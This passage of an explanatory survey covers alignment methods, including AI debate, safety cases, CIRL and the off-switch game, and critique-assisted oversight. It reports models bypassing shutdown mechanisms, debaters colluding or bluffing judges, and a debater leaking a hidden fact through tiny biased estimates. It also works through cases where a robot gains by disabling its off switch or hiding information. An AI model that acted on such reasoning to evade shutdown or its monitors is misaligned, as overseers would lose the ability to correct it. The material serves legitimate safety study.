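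The zero-sum reward discourages debaters from colluding. A debater loses whenever it keeps quiet about its opponent's error, so if it ever breaks an agreement to stay quiet, it gets a higher reward and training makes it more likely to do so again. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude, and training them so that colluding never increases their reward. They recommend that developers who already distrust a system first train it to debate, then occasionally run full debates while it is in use to catch bad behaviour.

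Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told both debaters to mislead the weaker judge. Alice was to give wrong answers, and Bob was to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Both obeyed at first, and in one early solution Alice wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training gradually overrode her instructions, and her accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in an ordinary debate. Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse.

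This is encouraging but mild evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim acquired in training. The remedy also requires Bob to break the agreement at least occasionally, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behavior that never occurs.

### Unequal roles

The DeepMind experiment used one model for both debaters, as Irving and colleagues had advised, to keep them evenly matched. Bob still had an advantage, because he could read Alice's finished solution and tailor his attack to it, while she had to write a solution that would survive any attack.

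Word limits are one way to restore the balance. Wells and colleagues suggest two others: a large penalty for Bob if Alice can show that a criticism is spurious, and final statements that both sides write at the same time, so that nobody has the last word. They don't know whether such changes will produce robust rules or just expose subtler weaknesses. Someone would also have to decide which criticisms are spurious, and if that is the same judge, Alice has a new reason to mislead it.

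If one model plays both roles, learning to attack solutions may interfere with learning to write them, but two separate models would take up twice as much memory.

### Unstable training

Each debater's best strategy depends on the other's, so it changes as both learn. To check for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had warned about, Kenton and colleagues tested each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, after which both roughly levelled off. The researchers saw no clear cycles. To keep training stable, they had reduced the size of each update to a quarter of what they used without a critic, which slowed training.

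Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had much less success with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice divides a claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. They trained models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed Alice. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%.

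Guan and Hou conclude that training won't necessarily find the honest strategy even when the rules make honesty the best one. The warning is fair, but their experiment is a weak test of the protocol. The models seem to have been too small to break up an argument sensibly, which would have limited the effect of the incentives. They also trained Bob to match verdicts from a stronger model rather than to win the zero-sum game that the theory describes.

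The proposed remedy is to train in stages. Developers would first make sure the final verdicts are reliable, then collect sensible subclaims and train Bob on them until his estimates are accurate. They would then hold Bob fixed while Alice learns against him. After that, both would learn together, with Alice changing more slowly. Finally, developers would run tests with deliberately obfuscated arguments.

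### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

Even if the judge always reached the right verdict, a debater could still use its arguments for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where the bridge is in fact unsafe and there are many true ways to show it. A debater that wants people to blame the maintenance crew can choose the evidence that points to neglected maintenance. It wins the debate and the verdict is correct, but the judge also comes away blaming the crew, which was not the question under debate.

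They study a precise version of this in doubly efficient debate, a protocol in which Alice writes out every step of a long argument. When a step involves chance or human judgement, she estimates the probability of a particular result. Bob can challenge her estimate, but the judge sides with him only if it is clearly wrong. Alice also knows whether a hidden statement is true. She adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if the statement is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

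No single estimate gives her away. Similarly, one toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time reveals almost nothing, but 10,000 tosses will produce about 5,100 heads, which a fair coin rarely does. Holland and colleagues prove that the information about the hidden fact in a debate of T steps grows at least in proportion to

$$\min\{1,\ \Delta^2 T\}$$

Doubling the number of steps doubles how much the record reveals, and doubling Alice's bias, Δ, quadruples it, until the record reveals most of what there is to know. Alice wins about as often as an unbiased debater as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and is larger when the final answer depends more strongly on individual judgements. For d = 150, Δ has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, so she would need millions of steps to reveal much.

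Their remedy gives Bob a second kind of challenge, based on Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, but a constant bias remains. The check catches any bias of at least 1/(d√W), so a window of more than 256 steps starts to catch biases that previously escaped challenge. Under this rule, a biased Alice wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice who is right still wins at least 60%. The judge has more work because she has to check the whole window.

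The proof and the bridge example pose slightly different problems. In the proof, the check can detect Alice's estimates because they are slightly false. If the debater in the bridge example only selects which evidence to mention and reports it accurately, it makes no errors that Bob could average. An opponent could mention the evidence that points elsewhere, but has no reason to when the verdict doesn't depend on it. Holland and colleagues ran no experiment, so it is unknown whether debaters would learn this behaviour or whether it would affect what people believe.

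### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is sabotage, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system to be honest through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

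1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the system is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Winning debates supports only the first claim, and not conclusively, because a debater with a high win rate may have a weak opponent or a judge that is easy to fool. Buhl and colleagues also require exploration guarantees, which ensure that the system tries a wide enough range of behaviour during training. Without them, a system could avoid learning to expose lies by never trying to, and collusion could survive in the same way.

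Judge hacking threatens the second claim most directly. In the DeepMind experiment, one model played both Alice, whose answers improved, and Bob, who bluffed. Developers would discard Bob's arguments but still use the model that learned to make them. No experiment has yet measured whether learning to bluff makes the model more or less honest outside debates.

Continued training is meant to support the third claim. It would need a judge that stays reliable as the research moves on to new questions, but the best evidence so far comes from mathematics problems with a single right answer, which research questions often lack.

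The fourth claim is needed because debate would make the system only mostly honest. A company can survive a false result if other researchers repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it, but it may not survive a single dishonest action that gives the system control over its own training. Debate alone would therefore not justify giving the system access that makes such an action possible. The four claims also concern honesty and error, so they would not rule out a system that tells the truth selectively to serve its own aim.

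## Conflict and worst cases in a cooperative game

CIRL assumes that the robot has the same payoff as the human, but it doesn't explain how to build such a robot. If a robot has some other aim, the theorems don't apply to it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute between two research groups, explains why the assumption is hard to satisfy. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour offers no obvious way to include an instruction such as "be unsure what the human wants". Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's inventors, replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, already combines the two, but its developers could train it only because they knew the plan of every house.

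Current models don't reliably accept being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which a language model working through several tasks learned that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's message. These models were not CIRL robots, so the results don't contradict the theory, but they show that a useful system won't automatically let people stop it.

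### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot that shares the human's payoff will let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three options:

- act at once, which gives her U
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

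The argument that the robot should wait rests on four premises:

1. The robot wants only what is good for the human.
2. It doesn't know whether U is positive or negative.
3. She does know, and she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative.
4. Her decision is the robot's only source of further information, and waiting for it costs nothing.

If the human allows the action, it must be good for her, and if she switches the robot off, she has prevented something bad. So waiting for her decision is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

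Suppose a robot wants to throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner, and otherwise it is worth −10 because she still needs them. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, it is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10 \times \varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

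The robot therefore waits only if ε is below 0.4. The result changes if the robot is more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 | waits |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | acts |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 | waits |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | acts |

In this example, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. As the robot learns more about her, she must be increasingly reliable before it will let her correct it.

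Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means more random decisions. If β is 5, she allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting beats its best alternative by

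$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain of that value and when her decisions depend more closely on it. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. A switch triggered by lightning would bring only this loss, so the robot would have no reason to keep it.

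The paper considers some refusals to wait acceptable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But the same formula applies to adults, and the robot's own estimates determine which users it treats like the toddler. How one models human error also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game that begins with a random draw of the action's value. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic for the irrational human in this version to try to get the worst result for herself.

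A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it waits more often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a partly rational human can keep control only if the robot represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that makes a single best guess would therefore not be enough.

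### An error the robot doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose reward formula may be wrong. The human recommends actions, but the robot decides. It can do a safe task worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky task is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

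The faulty robot believes the risky task is worth either 2 or 54, so it always chooses it. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Averaged over all cases, this loss is 2.5, which is more than she could gain from the rest of the game.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. When the human presses it, the faulty robot learns something about θ, but no value of θ would make it prefer to shut down. The argument for waiting depended on the robot being unsure only about things it could learn from the human's decision, and this robot is certain of its formula.

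The result improves if the programmer makes the robot shut down whenever she presses an off switch, whatever it has calculated. She can then recommend the safe task and press the switch if the robot starts the risky one. The payoff is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky task by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

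Carey tries to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that works properly shuts down instead of doing anything useful. Another approach is to give the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

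Testing the robot first may not reveal the error either. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot follow orders for a trial period and then defer permanently if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart, such as shutting down and turning off its screen. It would predict every order correctly during the trial, then turn off its screen whenever it meant to shut down.

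Carey concludes that an off switch of last resort should depend on as little of the system as possible. Ideally, a small module with verified code would be able to override the robot, and the robot would have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey considers this quite feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide a design. Since he built his examples to fail, they don't show how common such errors would be. But people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so a switch that works only when everything else is correct has a serious weakness.

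Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority over the robot's other objectives. The term comes from dictionaries, which put "azure" before "bad" because only the first letter matters when the first letters differ. Likewise, no amount of reward from a task could justify evading shutdown. This would stop Carey's robot from disobeying an order to gain 54 points, as long as the programmer got the priority rule right.

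### A robot that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it is uncertain what the human wants, but this uncertainty may not last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this objection "fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned all it can about the human's preferences, it has no further reason to defer to her, and it may resist shutdown before then so that it can finish learning.

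In the blog post's example, a robot considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The robot now knows that blue paperclips were wrong but can't tell which of the other two is right, so letting people decide looks better than guessing. But it could also resist shutdown, find out which of the two they prefer, and make that. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, this would be very bad for them.

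This is an objection to the fourth premise of the off-switch game, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

This could happen with the pile of papers. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, but the robot can find out from her emails whether she needs the papers and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 5, and relying on the emails is worth 5.5. If the emails suggest that she doesn't need the papers, the robot's probability that it should throw them out rises from 60% to 97%. If she then presses the switch, and her errors are independent of the robot's, the probability falls only to 76%, so the robot still prefers to throw out the papers.

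If the robot's estimates are right, its disobedience benefits her, because she gets 5.5 on average instead of 5. Some defenders of CIRL accept this and compare the robot to good parents, who don't do everything a furious toddler demands. But if the robot misunderstands how she writes, and its reading of her emails is no better than a coin toss, she gets 1 on average instead of 5.

Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start, which they should never do. He said that a robot that could still learn something would act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that if the robot ended up with a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, they would probably be much better off than without its help.

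Yudkowsky answered that a robot can stop learning before it is certain, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now. He agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he thinks that any rule people currently know how to write would lead the robot to a goal very far from what people want. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the robot off, but that is different from the robot letting people do so.

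According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a robot's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that nobody can correct. Russell is right that the starting probabilities matter. If the robot initially gives the true goal a one-in-a-million probability and each observation doubles its odds, that goal becomes the most likely one after about 20 observations. If the initial probability is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

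A robot that considers every possible goal can still infer the wrong one if its human model is misspecified, because the evidence may then not favour the true goal. The robot that booked a trip to Alaska had never ruled out that the traveller liked warmth, but its human model did not allow for her false belief about her passport.

The argument from fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't protect people from such errors indefinitely, but it doesn't show how large the errors would be. A robot that had read what people write would need a very strange model of humans to conclude that people don't mind being killed, but subtler mistakes are easier to imagine. The argument also doesn't settle how long a robot would go on learning. If it expected to act for centuries, it might find it worthwhile to spend many years learning what people want before doing anything irreversible.

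### Deference over many rounds

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to many rounds. ("Corrigibility" is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.) Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. The robot proposes the harmful action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey if this were the only round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next.

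Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem, as long as she chooses correctly between them. She can say "wait" if she rejects the current proposal but may want something else later, so "shut down" means she wants nothing further.

Like clarifying questions, waiting for her approval takes her attention. If each question about the papers lowers the payoff by 1, the robot that is 95% sure gets 8.5 by waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes, and 9 by acting at once. The post suggests that such failures may be fairly mild, since its robots usually pause or look for more information instead of carrying out a plan that the human has rejected. A commenter argues that errors in the robot's model of the human matter more than human irrationality, because a robot that knows exactly how a person goes wrong can still learn what she wants.

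*The Oversight Game* addresses the demands of oversight on human attention by adding a control layer around an already trained AI agent. At each step, the layer either lets the agent act or asks for oversight, while the human decides whether to trust the agent or check it. If the layer doesn't ask, the human can't intervene. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the layer can't benefit from acting more independently if doing so harms the human. The main condition is that whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single shared quantity changes by exactly the same amount as that player's payoff. A game with identical payoffs always satisfies this condition.

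Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulated grid with patches of lava. The layer learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the simulated human learned to check there. The agent never entered the lava, even though the human knew nothing about the agent's task and only picked safe moves at random. In a more realistic test, two language models with 30 billion parameters played the layer and the human while an agent used software tools, and safety violations became less frequent. One possible violation was giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Designers don't have to correct the agent itself, but they still have to write suitable rewards for the layer and recognise what counts as a violation.

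### Treating a written reward as evidence

Carey's robot acted as if its reward formula could not be wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted, rather than as the goal itself.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that follows the reward function literally may walk straight across it.

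Inverse reward design assumes that the designer tends to write a reward function that works well in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

V is how well the robot would behave in the test environment, judged by the true reward, if it followed the written one. β is how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Because the test maps had no lava, V is the same whatever she thinks of lava. The robot can infer that she prefers dirt to grass, but it remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

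The robot then cautiously chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the reward functions it still considers plausible. Suppose a short cut across the lava saves 5 points, and the lava might be worth anything between 0 and −100. In the worst case, the short cut loses 95 points overall, so the robot goes round.

The robot would also go round a harmless carpet if the test maps had no carpets. This caution does little harm when there is an easy detour, but in a place full of new things the robot might do almost nothing. Asking the designer would help but, as usual, would take up her time. The method protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, but not against a mistake in the code that makes the inference, which was Carey's concern.

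### Why a helpful assistant may hide information

Even an assistant that has exactly the human's goal and plays perfectly may keep information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. An action interferes with observations, in the paper's definition, if it gives the human less information than another available action with otherwise identical effects. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant might do this.

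One reason for an assistant to interfere with what the user observes is to communicate. Suppose an assistant can show or hide the reviews of each hotel on a list but can't send the user messages, and it knows that one of the hotels is about to close. If both understand that missing reviews mean "avoid this hotel", hiding them gives the user more important information than the reviews would. Each act of hiding removes information, but the assistant's policy as a whole keeps the user better informed. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

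The assistant may also hide information to learn what the human wants. Suppose she usually chooses whatever looks best at the moment, and a Thai restaurant is offering half-price meals. She would choose it over an Italian one whatever her tastes, so her choice would reveal nothing about them. If the assistant hides the discount, it can learn which food she prefers and make better bookings later. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she plays optimally and so takes into account what it needs to learn.

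The last reason to hide information is to prevent mistakes. Suppose one hotel is better than another by either 2 or 8 points, with equal probability, and the user follows the model of error from the off-switch game with β = 1. If she knows the difference is 2, she picks the worse hotel 12% of the time. If she knows only that the average difference is 5, she picks it 0.7% of the time. The same hotel is better in both cases, so the exact difference doesn't affect which one she should choose. Hiding it reduces her average loss from about 0.12 points to 0.03.

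Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception because, if the human knows the assistant's policy or has well-calibrated beliefs about what it might be, the interference makes her less certain but doesn't give her miscalibrated beliefs. But people rarely know an AI system's policy. A user who doesn't know what missing reviews mean might conclude that the hotel is new. An inspector would also have trouble telling this assistant from one that hides information for its own purposes, because both remove information from the screen. In their experiment, the more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere, even though interfering deprived the human of other useful information.

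Partial information also affects the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) keeps the shared payoff but lets each player observe things the other can't. An assistant may then avoid oversight even if the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose an assistant can install software updates in an office. It knows whether an update repairs a serious flaw or a minor one, but the human doesn't. She knows whether the office is busy, but the assistant doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and installing the update is worth:

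| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 13 | 3 |
| Minor flaw | 5 | −5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she refuses on busy days, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. Serious flaws then go unrepaired on those days, and the average result is 4.5. If the assistant instead repairs serious flaws without asking and waits only when the flaw is minor, the average is 5.25. It bypasses her only when installing the update is right on any day.

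Now suppose that she doesn't know whether the office is busy. The average value of an update is 4, so she allows all of them, and the assistant loses nothing by waiting every time. The assistant is therefore less willing to wait when the human has more information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that this can happen in general, and that giving the assistant less information can also make it less willing to wait.

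When the human knows more, the assistant defers less, but she gets 5.25 instead of 4. In this example, the assistant could wait every time without any loss if it could tell her how serious the flaw was. But the paper shows that letting the assistant communicate more doesn't always make it more willing to defer. Designers who want to keep control may therefore have to give up some of the payoff that both players are trying to maximise.

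### Several people with different wishes

Benavoli and colleagues show that, in the versions of the game they study, a robot's sole user has no reason to lie to it about what she wants. But when a robot serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, as in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), each person may gain at the others' expense by misleading it.

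Suppose a robot books a holiday for two friends, Carla and Dev:

| | Bali | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 11 |

The robot should choose Alaska. But if Carla pretends that Bali is worth 10 to her and Alaska nothing, the totals appear to be 13 for Bali and 7 for Alaska, and the robot books Bali. Carla gains 2 and Dev loses 4. If Dev exaggerates in the same way, both trips appear to be worth 10, and the robot can't tell which is better. It is still trying to help both of them, but they are competing to influence what it learns.

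Voting theory suggests that no simple rule will solve this. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards people for misreporting what they want.

Fickinger and colleagues looked at whether people would stay honest if misleading the robot meant giving up things they wanted. In their game, people first make choices for themselves, and the robot learns from these before acting for everyone. To convince it that she dislikes Alaska, Carla might have to turn down Alaskan trips that she would have enjoyed. If she loses 3 by doing this and gains 2 from the robot's mistake on one holiday, she has no reason to mislead it. But if the robot will book ten holidays for the two friends, she gains 20. The initial loss therefore deters lying less when the robot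 will use what it has learned for a long time.

Another remedy from economics is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. Carla would gain 2 by changing the decision with her report, but she would have to pay 4, the amount Dev would lose. Honesty is then her best strategy, provided money can measure what both of them want. It is doubtful that money can do so for many of the choices people might leave to an AI system.

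### Opponents inside the learning algorithm

Some methods of learning from demonstrations pit a learner against an opponent even though nobody involved has conflicting interests. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, consider a learner that watches an expert but doesn't know how much each aspect of the expert's behaviour matters. For a driver, these might be speed and safety. The learner picks a way of driving π, and the opponent picks weights w that are never negative and add up to 1:

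$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \left(\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_i(\text{expert})\right)$$

μᵢ is the average score on aspect i. The learner tries to beat the expert by as much as possible, while the opponent looks for the weights that make the learner compare worst. Suppose the expert scores 3 for speed and 6 for safety, and the learner has two options:

| Learner's option | Speed | Safety | Opponent puts all the weight on | Lead over the expert |
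|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 8 | 4 | Safety | −2 |
| Drive well | 4 | 7 | Either | +1 |

The learner chooses the second option because it beats the expert whatever the true weights are. The learner could always match the expert by copying it, so in theory it never has to do worse. Inverse reward design is cautious in the same way, since the robot also prepares for the worst reward function it considers plausible.

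*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) doesn't need a list of aspects that matter. Its opponent is a network called a discriminator, which looks at a situation s and an action a and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the learner and not the expert. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, the two play

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

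The discriminator is trained to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner is trained to make this impossible. If a certain situation and action make up 30% of the learner's behaviour and 10% of the expert's, the best estimate of the probability that they came from the learner is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The learner then gets less reward for that action and takes it less often. When the learner behaves just like the expert, the best estimate is 50% for every situation and action. In Ho and Ermon's simulated control tasks, the learner usually came close to the expert's performance with few demonstrations.

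A discriminator that always answers 50% doesn't explain what the expert was trying to achieve. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) design the discriminator so that a reward function can be recovered from it. Here D is the probability that the action came from the expert:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in situation s, and f is a learned score. The researchers split f into a reward for the current state and a correction for how promising each state is. Under certain conditions, the first part recovers the true reward function up to a constant, and a robot can use it again when its surroundings or its body change. In one test, the method learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and used it to train another with two of its legs disabled.

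In all three methods, the opponent is part of the calculation and has no interests of its own. Syed and Schapire's opponent is a set of weights, and a discriminator is a network that developers can discard after training. Neither gains anything if the robot later fails to help someone. A trained debater may also have no interests outside its game, but it earns its reward from a judge whom it can mislead. A discriminator can't improve its score by misleading a judge, because the algorithm already knows which actions came from the expert. The learner can still exploit a discriminator's mistakes for a time, much as a system trained with RLHF can exploit a reward model, but further training of the discriminator tends to correct them.

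The contest also can't correct flaws in the demonstrations. If the expert has a bad habit, the discriminator penalises a learner that lacks it. Syed and Schapire's learner can do better than the expert, but only on the aspects of behaviour its designers thought to measure.

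## Combining debate with preference learning

A developer could use debate and preference learning one after the other. Two AI systems would first debate the facts, so that a person knows what she is choosing between. An assistant would then treat her choice as evidence of what she wants.

Suppose a patient is choosing between two treatments. The stronger one adds a year to her life but causes months of nausea. If she wrongly believes that both work equally well, she will pick the gentler one whether she cares more about time or comfort, so an assistant watching her learns nothing about which matters more to her. Now suppose a debate corrects her belief. If she follows her values 90% of the time and the assistant started with even odds on whether she cares more about time or comfort, seeing her choose the stronger treatment raises the probability that she cares more about time to 90%. The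 debate helps the assistant learn her preference by removing the false belief that hid it.

As of October 2026, no published system appears to run a debate inside an assistance game. Researchers have built some of the parts separately and have only proposed others.

### Assistants that help to judge the next system

The oldest of these proposals is recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, put forward as a research direction. It extends the method behind RLHF to work that a person can't judge alone:

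1. A person trains an assistant, A₁, on tasks whose results she can judge.
2. A₁ helps her judge the work of a more capable system, A₂, and her feedback trains A₂.
3. A₂ helps her judge A₃, and so on.

One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the person training it far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and she can train an assistant to do it by ordinary reward modelling.

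The person has to divide the evaluation so that it covers everything she cares about. For instance, if no assistant checks whether a novel copies an existing book, the system could get the top score by copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system propose a list of things to check while another points out what is missing. This adds an element of debate to preference learning, though the person's feedback still determines the reward.

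The proposal assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They hope that using several assistants, or training some to look for errors, would keep mistakes from growing.

They also discuss CIRL and debate as alternatives that developers could combine with other approaches. They object that CIRL replaces the problem of writing a reward function with the problem of writing a prior over reward functions, and that if a person knew her own reward function, as CIRL assumes, she could simply tell the robot what it is. They also ask whether people can still judge debates well when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

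### Critiques for human raters

Researchers have tested one step of this scheme, in which a model's criticism helps a person rate another model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. Raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

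Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore detect that an answer is bad without giving the rater a reason she can check.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code from OpenAI's RLHF data. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that people would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell which critiques had found them.

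CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. The recorded preferences therefore included approvals of work whose faults the raters had missed.

CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real problems but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

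$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose a critique of two passages scores 3.0, a critique of five scores 2.4, and each passage adds λ to the score. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 3.2 to 2.9, but if λ is 0.3, the longer one does, at 3.9 to 3.6. A developer can therefore set λ according to how many false alarms they will accept to find more bugs. Contractors who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones.

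All these methods depend on the help being easier to check than the original work. Confirming a bug, for example, is easier than finding it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes critiquing the critiques themselves. A first critique compares two answers, a second compares two such critiques, and so on.

### What raters do with the help

Giving raters more help doesn't always improve their ratings. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. People without help did better on those 280, so the researchers tested which parts of the fact-checker's output would help them further.

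Showing raters search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on sentences it had judged wrongly. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was about 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lower than that of unaided raters when it was wrong.

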